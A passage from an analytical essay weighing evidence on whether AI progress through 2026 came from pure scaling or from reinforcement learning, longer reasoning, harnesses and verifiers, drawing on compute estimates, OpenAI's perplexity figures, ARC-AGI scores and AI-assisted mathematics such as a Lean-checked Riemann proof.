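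The two effects are partly connected. A base model given room for 30 times as many tokens might produce only rambling text, so it needs reinforcement learning before the extra length is worth paying for. Ord's division still matters for costs. In his illustration, the first round of reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training, while answers 30 times longer cost 30 times as much every time somebody uses the model.

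Ord then compared the slopes of two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score on an AIME test from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

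On other tests too, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which Ord thinks had roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore seems to improve performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference.

To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord estimated what it would take to match the gain from one full GPT generation, which has meant about 100 times more pretraining compute:

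1. Multiplying training compute by 100 is worth about as much as multiplying inference compute by 1,000.
2. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain.
3. Matching a GPT generation would therefore take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is so inefficient partly because it gives the model little information. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that pretraining provides more than 10,000 times as much information for the same amount of compute.

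Scaling up reinforcement learning was still well worth the extra compute at first, because companies had used so little for it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total by only about 9%. But a chart that xAI published in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that ratio, multiplying reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Each further tenfold increase raises the total nearly tenfold.

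A millionfold increase in compute from Grok 4 would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres the size of the original, and powering them with five years of the world's electricity. Ord concluded that another tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning, but that the gains from scaling reinforcement learning with relatively little compute were nearly over.

Ord's millionfold figure depends heavily on his first step, which implies that replacing each order of magnitude of training takes 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference. The Hex experiments that Aschenbrenner cited gave 1.2. At that rate, replacing a hundredfold increase in pretraining takes 10^2.4 times as much inference and 10^4.8, or about 63,000, times as much reinforcement learning. This is about a sixteenth of Ord's figure, but still far more than anyone could buy.

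Ord's evidence on reinforcement learning is also thin. OpenAI removed the compute figures from o1's charts, the clearest comparison comes from one mathematics competition, and the charts show particular training methods that researchers could improve. His numbers give good reason to doubt that companies can keep scaling up the same reinforcement learning methods forever, but they are weaker evidence about what better methods could do.

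### Falling prices and a rising index

Long answers become less of a problem if each token gets cheaper. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. For matching the original GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions, the factor was about 40. At that rate, falling prices would offset a hundredfold increase in inference cost in about 15 months. At the slowest rate, ninefold per year, they would take a little over two years.

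This partly answers Ord's worry about cost, but mainly for abilities that the best models already have. People who want the newest ability pay the full price until cheaper models catch up. Some of the fall in price also comes from better training, so counting it as progress in both models and inference would count it twice. Meanwhile, reasoning models have been using more tokens, which offsets some of the saving.

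The Capabilities Index is stronger evidence that the new kinds of scaling worked. According to Epoch AI, the best score since September 2024 has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models and by 6 without them. New models also overtake the leader sooner. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months.

At 6 points a year, going from GPT-4.5's score to GPT-5's score of 150 would have taken about two years, until early 2027. GPT-5 reached that score less than six months after GPT-4.5 was released.

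The 8-point difference between the two rates doesn't measure what reasoning adds, because the rates don't come from a controlled experiment. Epoch AI's line of record-setting non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5, because companies stopped leaving reasoning out of their best models. Later reasoning models also had better base models, and Epoch AI counts the resulting gains in the reasoning line.

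Pairs of related models give a better idea of how much reasoning adds. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than a month later. R1 scores 139.7 and the original V3 scores 133.1, so reasoning added about 6.6 points, or more than a year of progress at the rate of non-reasoning models. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3 model, and the reasoning version scored 5.7 points higher. An early reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 1 point higher than the ordinary version.

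Switching reasoning on adds about 6 points, which is a large gain, but it happens only once per base model. The best score has risen by about 26 points since the first reasoning models, so most of the rise must have come from better reasoning, better base models, or both.

Ord's forecast of a slowdown hasn't come true on this index. In the eight months after he wrote, the best score rose from 150.3 to 162.5, which is faster than the average since 2024. But he had also assumed that pretraining had stalled, which no longer seems to be true.

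### OpenAI's figures for its base models

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Companies usually keep these figures secret. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss, so it measures what pretraining has achieved before any reinforcement learning or long reasoning.

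OpenAI takes the measurement on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The company had used its code this way long before it published the results. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an interview with the team behind that model, quotes a joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is one large store of a company's code). Private code is useful because a model can't have memorised it from the web. If the test resembled the training data too closely, a model that only memorised better would appear more intelligent.

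The post's main figures, and one that Microsoft added for its own model, are below. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

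Pachocki matches each level with an ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw large gains in mathematics and cybersecurity.

The pace at which loss fell matters more for judging pure scaling. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the graph in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Loss began to fall steadily with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

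Combining this with the Capabilities Index roughly separates the effect of pretraining from that of everything else. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, and GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher than GPT-4.5, although the models in each pair have a similar loss. If the graph is right, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and longer reasoning, as Zvi concludes.

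This comparison slightly understates what pretraining has achieved. A smaller base model that matches an older, larger one makes long reasoning more practical because each token takes less compute, a saving that the loss alone doesn't show.

The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worry that the graph doesn't correct for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss averages 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96 per token. A real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o could therefore look like no change.

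Microsoft's figure avoids this problem because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test. MAI-2's result is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies with other tokenizers divide the loss by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens.

Pachocki also says that testing on code is a poor way to judge GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. If OpenAI put more code into the training data in 2026, the test would instead overstate recent models' gains in general ability. Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data is small.

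Even if loss were measured perfectly, the better model wouldn't always have the lower loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity ranks a more confident model higher only if its accuracy is correspondingly higher. Suppose two models answer four yes-or-no questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on three questions and 0.01 on the fourth, so its average loss is 1.23. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55 on two questions and 0.45 on the other two, so its average loss is only 0.70. The first model gets three questions right and the second gets two, but the first has the higher loss because of its one confident mistake.

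Pachocki himself lists four limits of perplexity as a measure: laboratories use different data, it doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it doesn't capture advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. He notes that long reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

The unknown floor makes the recent improvement hard to interpret. The loss fell by 16%, from 0.91 to 0.76, but if the irreducible loss on this code is 0.6, the avoidable part fell by almost half, from 0.31 to 0.16. Pachocki expects progress to slow near the floor, and expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence. That may be right, but it's dangerous to assume, because it would let OpenAI count any fall in the loss as progress, whether fast or slow. Only separate tests of ability could show whether a slowing curve meant that the model was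 nearly perfect or that pretraining was becoming less effective.

With those reservations, the figures are good evidence that pretraining was still improving in 2026, because the later models' base loss is well below anything OpenAI had reached by the time of GPT-4.5. The figures are much weaker evidence that scale alone caused the improvement. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Epoch AI had forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The lower loss fits that forecast, but better algorithms could also have produced it.

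The figures also can't show that a lower loss caused the new abilities. Zvi points out that everything has been improving at once, so a correlation between loss and abilities is easy to find. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The 2020 scaling hypothesis had the same gap between loss and abilities, though there is now better data on one of the two.

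### Did reasoning confirm scaling or replace it?

Supporters of scaling can say that reinforcement learning brings out what pretraining has already put into a model. Pachocki describes AI development as pretraining a model with many hidden abilities, then drawing them out with prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

In 2025 researchers at Tsinghua University compared reasoning models with their own base models. The reasoning models did much better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the base models solved at least as many problems. Reinforcement learning seemed to have made good solutions more likely without adding many new ones. But researchers at Nvidia later found that longer and more varied reinforcement learning did produce solutions that the base model never reached.

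DeepSeek's experiments also suggest that the strength of the base model matters. Reinforcement learning took its large model to 71% on the AIME, but the same kind of training took a much smaller model to only 47%. When DeepSeek instead trained that small model on reasoning written by R1, it reached 73%. The small model could learn good reasoning from examples, but seems to have been too weak to develop it through reinforcement learning alone. A larger base may matter most for the first model to acquire an ability, and much less for later models trained on its output.

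Supporters can also point out that OpenAI was working on reasoning before Orion disappointed. In November 2023, Reuters was already reporting on an internal OpenAI project to improve it. Gwern had imagined adding reinforcement learning to a large pretrained model. Three months before o1 appeared, Aschenbrenner listed longer thinking among the changes he expected and gave a rough estimate of its value. This is a success for scaling with additions, because he named the addition in advance.

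Critics see this as the history of a method that changed whenever it stopped working. In 2020, a larger text predictor gained new abilities without new methods. By 2025, OpenAI's best model used less training compute than the one before and depended on a training method that rewards correct answers. Marcus has argued that the change is even greater than this suggests, because models such as o3 can write and run ordinary computer programs while reasoning. He considers that a victory for neurosymbolic AI, an approach he had recommended for years that combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

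The critics have the better case against pure scaling. If its supporters had known in 2023 that OpenAI's base loss would barely improve for almost three years, they should have predicted a long pause in ability. Instead, the index rose 27 points, and pure scaling can't explain gains made while base loss was nearly flat. Its supporters can still argue that larger models kept getting better and that no company tested the idea with a really enormous run.

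Calling the reasoning models a replacement for scaling goes too far, because they all depend on a large pretrained model and improve as companies spend more compute on them. If the Tsinghua result holds widely, though, their success is an awkward one for scaling with additions. To the extent that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, future progress depends on pretraining, and a longer plateau in pretraining loss would have been a more serious problem for OpenAI.

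### What would have settled it

GPT-4.5 would have been a much clearer test of scaling if OpenAI had published its expectations before the training run. OpenAI probably had a forecast of the loss, as it did for GPT-4. It would also have needed to choose a few tests of ability, predict a range of scores for each, and say what it would conclude from a score below the range. For example, it might have predicted that ten times more pretraining would produce a score of 60% to 80% on the AIME. The actual score of 36.7% would then have been a clear failure for pure scaling, but it would have been a success if OpenAI had predicted 30% to 40%.

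A fair test would also need a comparison model. A laboratory could take two copies of one base model and use the same amount of additional compute to pretrain one further and train the other with reinforcement learning. It could then compare their scores at several fixed amounts of inference compute. Nobody has published such an experiment at the scale of GPT-4.5, so outsiders have to compare models that differ in size, age, data and training method.

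Supporters of scaling with additions would have to commit to a fixed list of additions. Aschenbrenner came fairly close with his list of expected improvements. Supporters should also have said how much compute each addition could use before it stopped being practical. A reasoning method that needs 63,000 or 1,000,000 times more compute for the next big gain may work in principle but can't be part of a plan.

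Marcus and other critics also needed to commit to predictions in advance. Marcus could have named the score at which he would count GPT-4.5 as a success for scaling, and said whether a pretrained network that learned to reason through reinforcement learning would count for or against his view. Without such commitments, both sides could interpret o1 as consistent with what they already believed.

OpenAI's Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better, though he set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI could test his expectation by choosing tasks that its 0.76 model fails, such as retaining new skills for a month without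 notes, and publishing the scores it expects at 0.70. If it reached 0.70 and the scores didn't improve, that would be evidence that lowering log-perplexity doesn't bring the abilities still missing.

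## Predicted limits put to the test: ARC-AGI and new mathematics

Some critics of scaling have named abilities they expected LLMs to lack at any size. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that LLMs would struggle to learn unfamiliar tasks from a few examples. Other critics have said LLMs only recombine ideas from their training data and so can't make discoveries. We can check both predictions without knowing how loss relates to intelligence.

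### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that AI researchers had been confusing intelligence with skill. With enough practice data or hand-written rules, a developer can get almost any amount of skill at a fixed task, and the resulting system may be useless at everything else. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his measure is the average over many tasks of

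generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Suppose two systems become equally good at a game, and each starts with 10 units of knowledge. The first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 990. The formula divides by priors plus experience, which is 20 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so by this measure the first is 50 times as intelligent at that game. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real system, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and no general method can find that length.

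As a practical substitute, he made a set of puzzles, later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In one puzzle, the first grids contain green lines on a black background. In the second grids, yellow fills the areas that the lines completely enclose. Most people see the rule in seconds. The puzzles need no language and only knowledge that children have, such as what an object is and how to count. ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, keeps some puzzles hidden so that models can't memorise the answers.

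### Three versions of the test

For years Chollet seemed to be right. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That June he told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because LLMs had drawn so much attention away from other research. Six months later an early version of o3 scored 75.7%. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models couldn't.

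ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. Several rules may interact, or a shape in one corner may determine which rule applies elsewhere. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can complete all the games. At launch, ARC Prize scored each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. An AI that finishes every level but needs twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%.

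| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| December 2024 | o3, early version | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | ARC-AGI-2 | about 3% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 98% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 77.1% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
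| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's three scores are good evidence for Chollet's side. The model had nearly mastered the first set of puzzles but could do almost nothing in the games. The squared scoring slightly exaggerates this failure, since a player who succeeds slowly also scores close to zero. The critics kept their advantage for less than six months.

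### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same day. It uses its standard harness for every company's models and treats Astra's score on that harness, 62.7%, as the one to compare with other models' scores. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the text that the model can see at one time. A long game produces more history than a model can easily use, so a harness has to shorten or drop some of it.

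Because the model was the same, the 37-point gap measures the effect of the harness, not progress over time. The standard score understates what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software. But the 99.9% score isn't comparable to Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, since Opus 5 had no equivalent help. The gap also isn't evidence that OpenAI gave the model hints about the games, because better context management should help with almost any long task.

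Even a score of 62.7% may be closer to complete success than it looks. Under the squared scoring, a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human would score about 63%. But a model that got full marks on two-thirds of the games and failed the rest could get a similar score, so the total alone doesn't show which happened.

Harnesses can also be very specific. ARC Prize's launch paper describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's features worked across the whole test, so this objection applies much less to them.

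OpenAI said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, while ARC Prize said that it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. Chollet had taken the same position on o3 in 2024, writing that passing ARC-AGI does not amount to achieving AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are also a narrow test under any definition of AGI. They are short and self-contained, have a definite way to win, and don't require the player to remember anything a week later.

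### What raised the ARC scores?

Crediting a success to scale requires a comparison in which scale changed and little else did. Several pairs of scores in ARC Prize's results come reasonably close to isolating one cause.

| What changed | Systems | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger pretrained model | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 4.5% | 10.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on the same base | DeepSeek-V3, R1 | ARC-AGI-1 | 7.3% | 15.8% |
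| 172 times more inference compute | o3, early version | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| A harness that tests and revises answers | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% |
| OpenAI's context features | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

GPT-4.5 more than doubled GPT-4o's score, so pretraining helped. But GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model and still failed nine out of ten puzzles. On this evidence, Chollet was right about pure scaling, at least at the sizes anyone had tried, but wrong if he meant that systems built around LLMs would also keep scoring poorly.

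The Gemini harness, built by a start-up called Poetiq, is a form of search with a verifier. The model proposes a solution, the software tries it on the example pairs, and the model revises it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had already used this kind of search in June 2024. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs per puzzle and chose among them by running them on the examples. He reported solving 50% of a set of public puzzles, while GPT-4o solved very few when it answered directly. Chollet could fairly count this as support for his view, because he had long recommended combining neural networks with a search over programs.

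None of the pairs isolates the effect of specially made data, which may have been large. OpenAI had trained the early o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The version it released in April 2025 scored no more than 53% in ARC Prize's tests, though it also used much less compute per puzzle. Later, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits in a puzzle by the colours ARC assigns to them, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. Its training data had evidently included ARC material. These models hadn't seen the hidden puzzles before, but they had been trained on puzzles of the same type. Outsiders don't know how much Astra was trained on similar games.

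Chollet's forecast about LLMs failed, but the scores do not refute his claim that they learn inefficiently. His formula divides by all the relevant experience a system has had. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions within a game, but no version of the test counts the trillions of tokens and the practice puzzles a model saw beforehand. A model can therefore score 99.9% and still be a very inefficient learner in his sense. Some alternatives to scaling are designed mainly to learn efficiently.

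### From set problems to open ones

Mathematics long seemed even harder for machines than puzzles did. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven "Millennium Prize" problems. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* quotes the mathematician Alain Connes, who said at the time that the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers".

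FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, was an easier test because the answers to its problems were already known. Its hardest problems, in Tier 4, are meant to resemble research. When the tier was introduced in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors that affected 42% of the whole benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The corrections changed the set of problems, but they can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%. Some caution is warranted because OpenAI had paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of its problems.

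Open problems are a much better test of discovery, because a model cannot have memorised the answer. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. Several independent mathematicians confirmed the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Quanta Magazine describes how Alpöge also used AI to construct an object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist, so a system that only repeated the literature would have got it wrong.

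On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, the one behind its September claim to have solved a Millennium problem about fluid flow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* puts the number of results at 706, while Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* puts it at 377. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

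The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous open problem in mathematics. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he says it combines many things that people had toyed with but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the 49-page argument to half a page.

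The critics were therefore partly right, because the model did recombine known ideas. But the combination was a major discovery that generations of experts had missed. If recombining is enough to solve problems like this, the objection that models only recombine is much weaker.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann used to study prime numbers in 1859. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below any number stays as close as possible to the standard estimate.

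Anthropic first left the problem largely to Claude. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that Claude had tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 subordinate copies of itself to vet them, while the staff did little more than encourage it. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a weaker result about the zeros. Anthropic says Alpöge and a colleague examined the work, and Claude and another employee produced a version that a computer could check. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, saw no way for any of Claude's approaches to prove the full hypothesis.

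According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge began a more serious attempt on 6 October and reached the main breakthrough on 15 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the four-page note in which he announced the proof on 20 November. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with determining its length. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me", and he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

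Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the axioms or from earlier steps, so Claude could make thousands of mistakes along the way without putting an error into the finished proof.

Lean can't check whether the theorem at the top of the file is the one people care about. But a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis already existed, written independently of the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The checkers confirmed that Alpöge had proved this statement.

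Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and, as Head Topics reports, ran several independently written checkers. One took 28 minutes and another a little over three. He also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement of 21 November in which the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the theorem's statement and its proof. Two of the checkers those organisations used have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

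The code was also far longer than necessary. On 25 November other Anthropic staff, again with Claude's help, published a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He has also begun an account for human readers, which had reached 265 pages but still lacked readable proofs of several steps.

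In early December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize, and its president told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (quoted in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, International Business Times Australia, 2026). The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. These conditions leave the prize undecided, but they give little reason to doubt the proof.

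### What produced the mathematics?

The proof required a skilled mathematician as well as a model. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a very skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a New York Times article excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* In August, Claude searched widely with almost no direction and failed, which supports his view. But the internal version of Claude that Alpöge had in the autumn may simply have been better. Anthropic could test this by giving the August model Alpöge's approach and the November model only the original request.

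Search with a verifier clearly mattered. Lean lets a model explore a huge number of arguments and keep the valid ones. Computer-checkable proofs are also ideal for reinforcement learning, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how much of this training its models received, or how much data it created specifically for mathematics. The harness also helped by letting Claude divide the August search among 60 copies of itself.

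Scale may explain some of the progress in mathematics. OpenAI's models began solving open problems at about the time its base models' loss fell well below GPT-4's. A stronger base model should propose good steps more often, and a verifier helps only if the model sometimes proposes one. But the companies improved their other methods over the same period, so the mathematical results are strong evidence for scaling with additions but little evidence about pure scaling.

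Physics has no checker as good as Lean. In November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who also works at OpenAI, used about 400 million tokens from GPT-6 Astra to write an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) calls it unverified and actively contested. The proposal may be right, but physicists will have to establish that themselves, and no amount of inference compute can replace an experiment.

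Mathematicians' own predictions had mixed results. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, from December 2025, Terence Tao expected AI to work through thousands of conjectures within a few years and solve a few high-profile ones. That forecast now looks good, though perhaps too cautious. Yet Understanding AI notes that he had recently speculated about 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had also said in March 2026 that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The link to Stepanov's method may be such a connection, but Alpöge says the idea for it was largely his own.

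On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, his former thesis adviser, found it credible and without major gaps. If the proof holds up, it will show that a person could prove the hypothesis without AI, though Alpöge and Claude needed only about six weeks.

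### Skalse's list of limits

Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023) collects reasons to doubt that scaled-up LLMs, even with minor additions, will lead to AGI. Skalse presents them as a summary of other people's doubts and says he finds some confusing. They are still unusually useful because several imply that LLMs will fail at specific things.

| Argument | What has tested it | Result by December 2026 |
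|---|---|---|
| A method that solves an easy version of a problem often can't solve the full version | ARC-AGI, mathematics | Systems kept advancing, but developers changed the methods |
| Predicting words is too different from doing original research | Open problems in mathematics | False for systems with further training; still open for prediction alone |
| Thought needs language-like structures, which neural networks lack | Long formal proofs | No wall so far |
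| Networks are like fixed circuits and can't learn program-like rules from a few examples | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Systems now do this for most grid puzzles |
| Models memorise cases and don't understand | Hidden puzzles, open problems | Memorised answers can't explain the successes |
| The data and compute needed may be impractical | Nothing decisive | Still open |

The argument about easy versions draws on older AI. Decision trees, a simple machine-learning method, can correctly classify 45% of the images in a standard test, but no version of them will reach 99%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's collapse on ARC-AGI-3 looked like another example of a method reaching its limit. Astra's success six months later shows that predicting that one method will stall is a poor way to predict whether the field will. The argument could still be right, since it applies to one method at a time and OpenAI is free to switch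 methods.

The argument about language-like thought comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Anyone who can imagine a blue block on a red block can also imagine a red block on a blue one, which suggests that the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts. According to the argument, neural networks have no such parts and should eventually reach a limit. A system that helps write thousands of interlocking formal proofs must handle this kind of structure somehow. But it writes much of that structure down, in its reasoning or in Lean, so a defender of Fodor can say that the text supplies what the network lacks. The argument is hard to refute because it doesn't include a specific limit.

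Skalse's best point may be that a lookup table storing all its training text would also predict words perfectly with enough data, and nobody would call that a route to AGI. Supporters of scaling therefore have to show that LLMs can reach AGI with a practical amount of data and compute. They have now shown that LLMs can solve problems within those limits that many experts thought would take AI decades, but they have not shown the same for AGI.

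### Where the critics still have evidence

Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. When OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, came out, even the best agents fully completed only a small share of its tasks. Full completion is a strict standard, because one mistake near the end can spoil an hour of good work, but it is also what an employer would want. Judging by ARC-AGI-3, though, a low score at release may not last a year.

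Writing is another weak point, and in late November 2026 Zvi still described AIs as remarkably bad at it. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel. They wrote better when she asked them to predict the next scene than to write it. Other users in the same post praised the prose of Google's Gemini Neon, so opinions differ even about the newest models.

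These weaknesses fit the idea that models improve fastest where software can check the result. No program can verify that a detective story is gripping, and a wedding can't be rerun to test another plan. If this explanation is right, more reinforcement learning of the current kind should keep improving mathematics and code much faster than prose and management. Supporters of scaling will have much stronger evidence that it produces general ability if the slower skills start catching up without a better way to score them.

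Chollet has changed his forecast more than his definition of AGI. In August 2025 he told Patel that he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to five, because models had begun to adapt to new problems. His company, Ndea, still pursues a different approach, combining deep learning with program search. He has also proposed that we will recognise AGI when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. Systems took about five years to pass 75% on ARC-AGI-1, 11 months on ARC-AGI-2 and, with OpenAI's harness, less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. By his standard the gap is closing quickly, although all three tests use small grids and finish within hours. No version of ARC-AGI has tested whether AI can learn an unfamiliar job over several months, as ordinary people can.

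## OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher

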